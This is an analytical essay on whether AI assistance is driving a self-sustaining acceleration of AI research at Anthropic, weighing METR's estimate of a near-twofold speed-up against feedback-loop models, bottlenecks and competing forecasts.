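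Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports a similar objection from Toby Ord, who argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If one allows for that jump, progress has been only about 1.4 times as fast. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research adds that the scores were the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, but not METR's main evidence overall.

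Outsiders therefore cannot resolve the disagreement. METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, partly because no burst of hiring, new supply of data or single breakthrough seems to explain why it has lasted. It thinks AI played a smaller role in late 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replies that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and was preparing to go public when it appeared.

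The measurements also have two problems. The benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate the improvement in other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is fairly good, but the exact factor and AI's share of it depend heavily on METR's judgement. Anthropic's safety policy draws a line at a twofold speed-up, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private numbers behind the August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's latest filing for its share sale says it has now crossed the twofold line, based on current progress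 and what it expects from its next models.

### Why a doubling may not be an explosion

If half of every gain comes back through the loop, the gains from each outside improvement add up to twice its direct effect, as in the earlier example. Under the model of Cunningham and colleagues with r = 1, a loop of strength L eventually makes capability grow 1/(1 − L) times as fast as it would without feedback. A steady twofold speed-up corresponds to L = 0.5, and a speed-up of 1.4 to L = 0.29. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in a twofold speed-up, the speed-up from AI is 1.8 and L is about 0.44. Even a steady threefold speed-up would mean an L of only 0.67.

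METR's result is therefore close to what the 0.56 in the calibration would produce, although this may be a coincidence. The conversion works only if progress has settled at its new rate. A loop stronger than 1 would also reach a twofold speed-up before going higher, and METR thinks the speed-up might still be growing. METR saw no clear shortage of compute, data or new ideas that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

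Doubling the rate of overall progress also requires more than doubling the rate of software progress. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI assistance speeds up research work but doesn't directly supply chips. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency used to grow threefold, the growth rate of software efficiency has to rise 3.4-fold for total progress to double. That would be a remarkable change in one year, and it is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI's researchers said they would trade for their agents. Anthropic might get more from AI than OpenAI does, but the mismatch is also a reason to take the lower estimates of Anthropic's speed-up seriously.

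Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. He compares the research gain that a better AI system passes on to its successor with the rate at which further progress gets harder. The loop amplifies itself if the ratio of the two is above 1, just as an outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person. More money and people can make progress fast while the ratio stays below 1. A loop with a ratio just above 1 can take years to become visible, especially if each new model takes long to develop. If the ratio is 1.2 and a development cycle takes four months, an extra improvement grows at most 1.73-fold in a year, however much research the company does within each cycle.

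Burtsev also shows why figures for a single company can mislead. Suppose each of two companies gets back 0.6 of every improvement through its own loop and another 0.5 from the other's discoveries. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a ratio of 1.1. AI companies learn from one another through publications, shared tools and people who change jobs, so the ratio for the whole industry could be above 1 even if Anthropic's is below it. However, the speed-up that METR measured may already come partly from ideas that Anthropic borrowed from its rivals.

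### Narrow acceleration and temporary spurts

The loop needs only skill at AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones improve at their old pace. Cunningham and colleagues think this is the more likely outcome in the near term, because training works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming, mathematics and optimizing algorithms.

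METR's result is compatible with progress speeding up only in narrow areas, since its evidence concerns well-specified tasks. But benchmarks can also understate progress. METR notes that Anthropic's mathematics scores haven't sped up much, even though AI systems have recently solved famous open problems. Narrow progress could also become broad if a system built to optimize algorithms found, for example, a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use.

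The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect can end before AI runs out of ways to improve the component it is working on. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that stage ten times as efficient would cut total compute to 55% of what it was, so training would be about 1.8 times as efficient. Even reducing that stage's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. The loop might be stronger than 1 for a while, but each gain would matter less than the last until AI learned to improve the other stage too. OpenAI's success rates of 79% for monitoring runs and 25% for writing some kinds of code suggest that its agents are uneven in this way.

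The recent gains are more likely to be a spurt than a lasting acceleration if most of them came from faster low-level code and better use of existing models. Similar gains in network design, data and learning methods would suggest that the feedback loop has more room to continue.

### Revenue and chips

The calculations so far have held the supply of chips fixed or let it grow independently of AI. In practice, better models earn more revenue, which companies spend on more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also describes a loop in which AI designs better chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) provides a general method for combining such loops. Cunningham and colleagues apply this method to AI companies by adding up three effects: the software loop, the extra revenue spent on training compute and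 data, and the extra revenue spent on experiments and AI researchers. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the sum is above 1.

A rough calculation suggests that revenue could have a large effect. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the ECI rose about 15 points a year. If better models caused all of that growth, each point raised revenue by about 7%. With s at 6.5, spending the revenue on training compute would add about 0.48 to the sum. Spending it on research compute, with an elasticity of 0.67, would add another 0.32. The total would then exceed 1 if the software loop contributed just over 0.2.

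These are closer to upper limits than to estimates. Revenue also grows as customers gradually adopt existing models, and most of the spending so far has come from investors. One company can grow quickly by taking a larger share of the market, but the whole industry's growth depends on how much AI adds to the economy, and there is little sign of any gain yet. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

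It also takes time to turn money into computing power. Local opposition, for example, stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The economic loops could therefore sustain a strong acceleration over years without causing one within months. They would matter most if software progress were already close to sustaining itself.

### Competing forecasts

Nathan Lambert doubts that the loop will cause a fast takeoff. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development but expects friction to make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Agents are good at optimizing a single measure, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says over 90% of the difficulty in good post-training is in getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse elsewhere. Extra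 agents also tend to repeat one another, and people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute.

His best precedent is AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the choice of network designs and settings. People were very excited about it during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his work. Current agents already do far more than AutoML did, so the precedent is weaker than his argument about managing many goals at once. The 1.4-fold reading of Anthropic's progress fits his view fairly well. Another year of progress at twice the old pace or faster, on tasks that are hard to score, would be strong evidence against it.

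The AI Futures Project expects the loop to have a much larger effect. Its scenario, *AI 2027*, predicts that by early 2027 AI will provide a speed-up like the one METR found, and that superintelligence will follow by the end of that year. Rodriguez therefore suggests that the world may be a few months ahead of the scenario. Reaching one milestone early is evidence for the project's account of how AI assistance grows, but it hardly tests the later, more important steps, in which AI systems have to replace human judgement. If the speed-up stayed near twofold through 2027, the scenario would be wrong about those steps.

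In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people. In a September 2026 paper, 22 researchers mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Both predictions are about automation, not self-sustaining acceleration.

In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20% that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) gave 8%. These figures now look low, though they are for a tripling across the industry, and the evidence is of a doubling at one company.

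Some well-informed people have changed their minds since METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He now says he was seriously wrong, and that the report greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. They can reasonably expect faster progress than they did before, but their forecasts require the feedback loop to get much stronger, and a measured doubling can't establish that it will.

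The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute at the end of November is more cautious. It describes AI systems that propose and test their own ideas in some projects while people still set the priorities and judge the results, and it gives reasons why progress could speed up or slow down.

### The data that companies could publish

Much of this uncertainty comes from missing information that AI companies already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues list what would help most.

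| Quantity | What outsiders have now | What companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency | Estimates from about 3 to 10 times a year | Training compute for models since 2024, and efficiency at several sizes of run |
| Research staff | Mostly total headcount | Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority |
| Compute that runs AI researchers | Almost nothing | Spending over time and by research area |
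| Total research budget | Occasional estimates from company filings | Yearly spending, with an index of what research inputs cost |
| Effect of better models on research | Surveys, counts of code and mixed benchmark results | Randomized trials, and the share of technical advances that AI produced |
| Effect of better models on funding | Revenue, at long intervals | How the cost of raising money changes as models improve |

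Data on efficiency and the research budget would allow a more precise estimate of r, and data on spending on AI researchers would make it possible to calculate u with the formula that doesn't need surveys. A randomized trial would be even better. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much they improve the software. Most existing studies compare AI with no AI, but the loop depends on how much each additional improvement in AI helps research.

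OpenAI supports legally requiring companies to track and report such indicators, and Anthropic has promised its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. McCandlish's worry about giving competitors a roadmap is reasonable for particular training methods, but it applies much less to this list, since most entries are totals, shares or growth rates.
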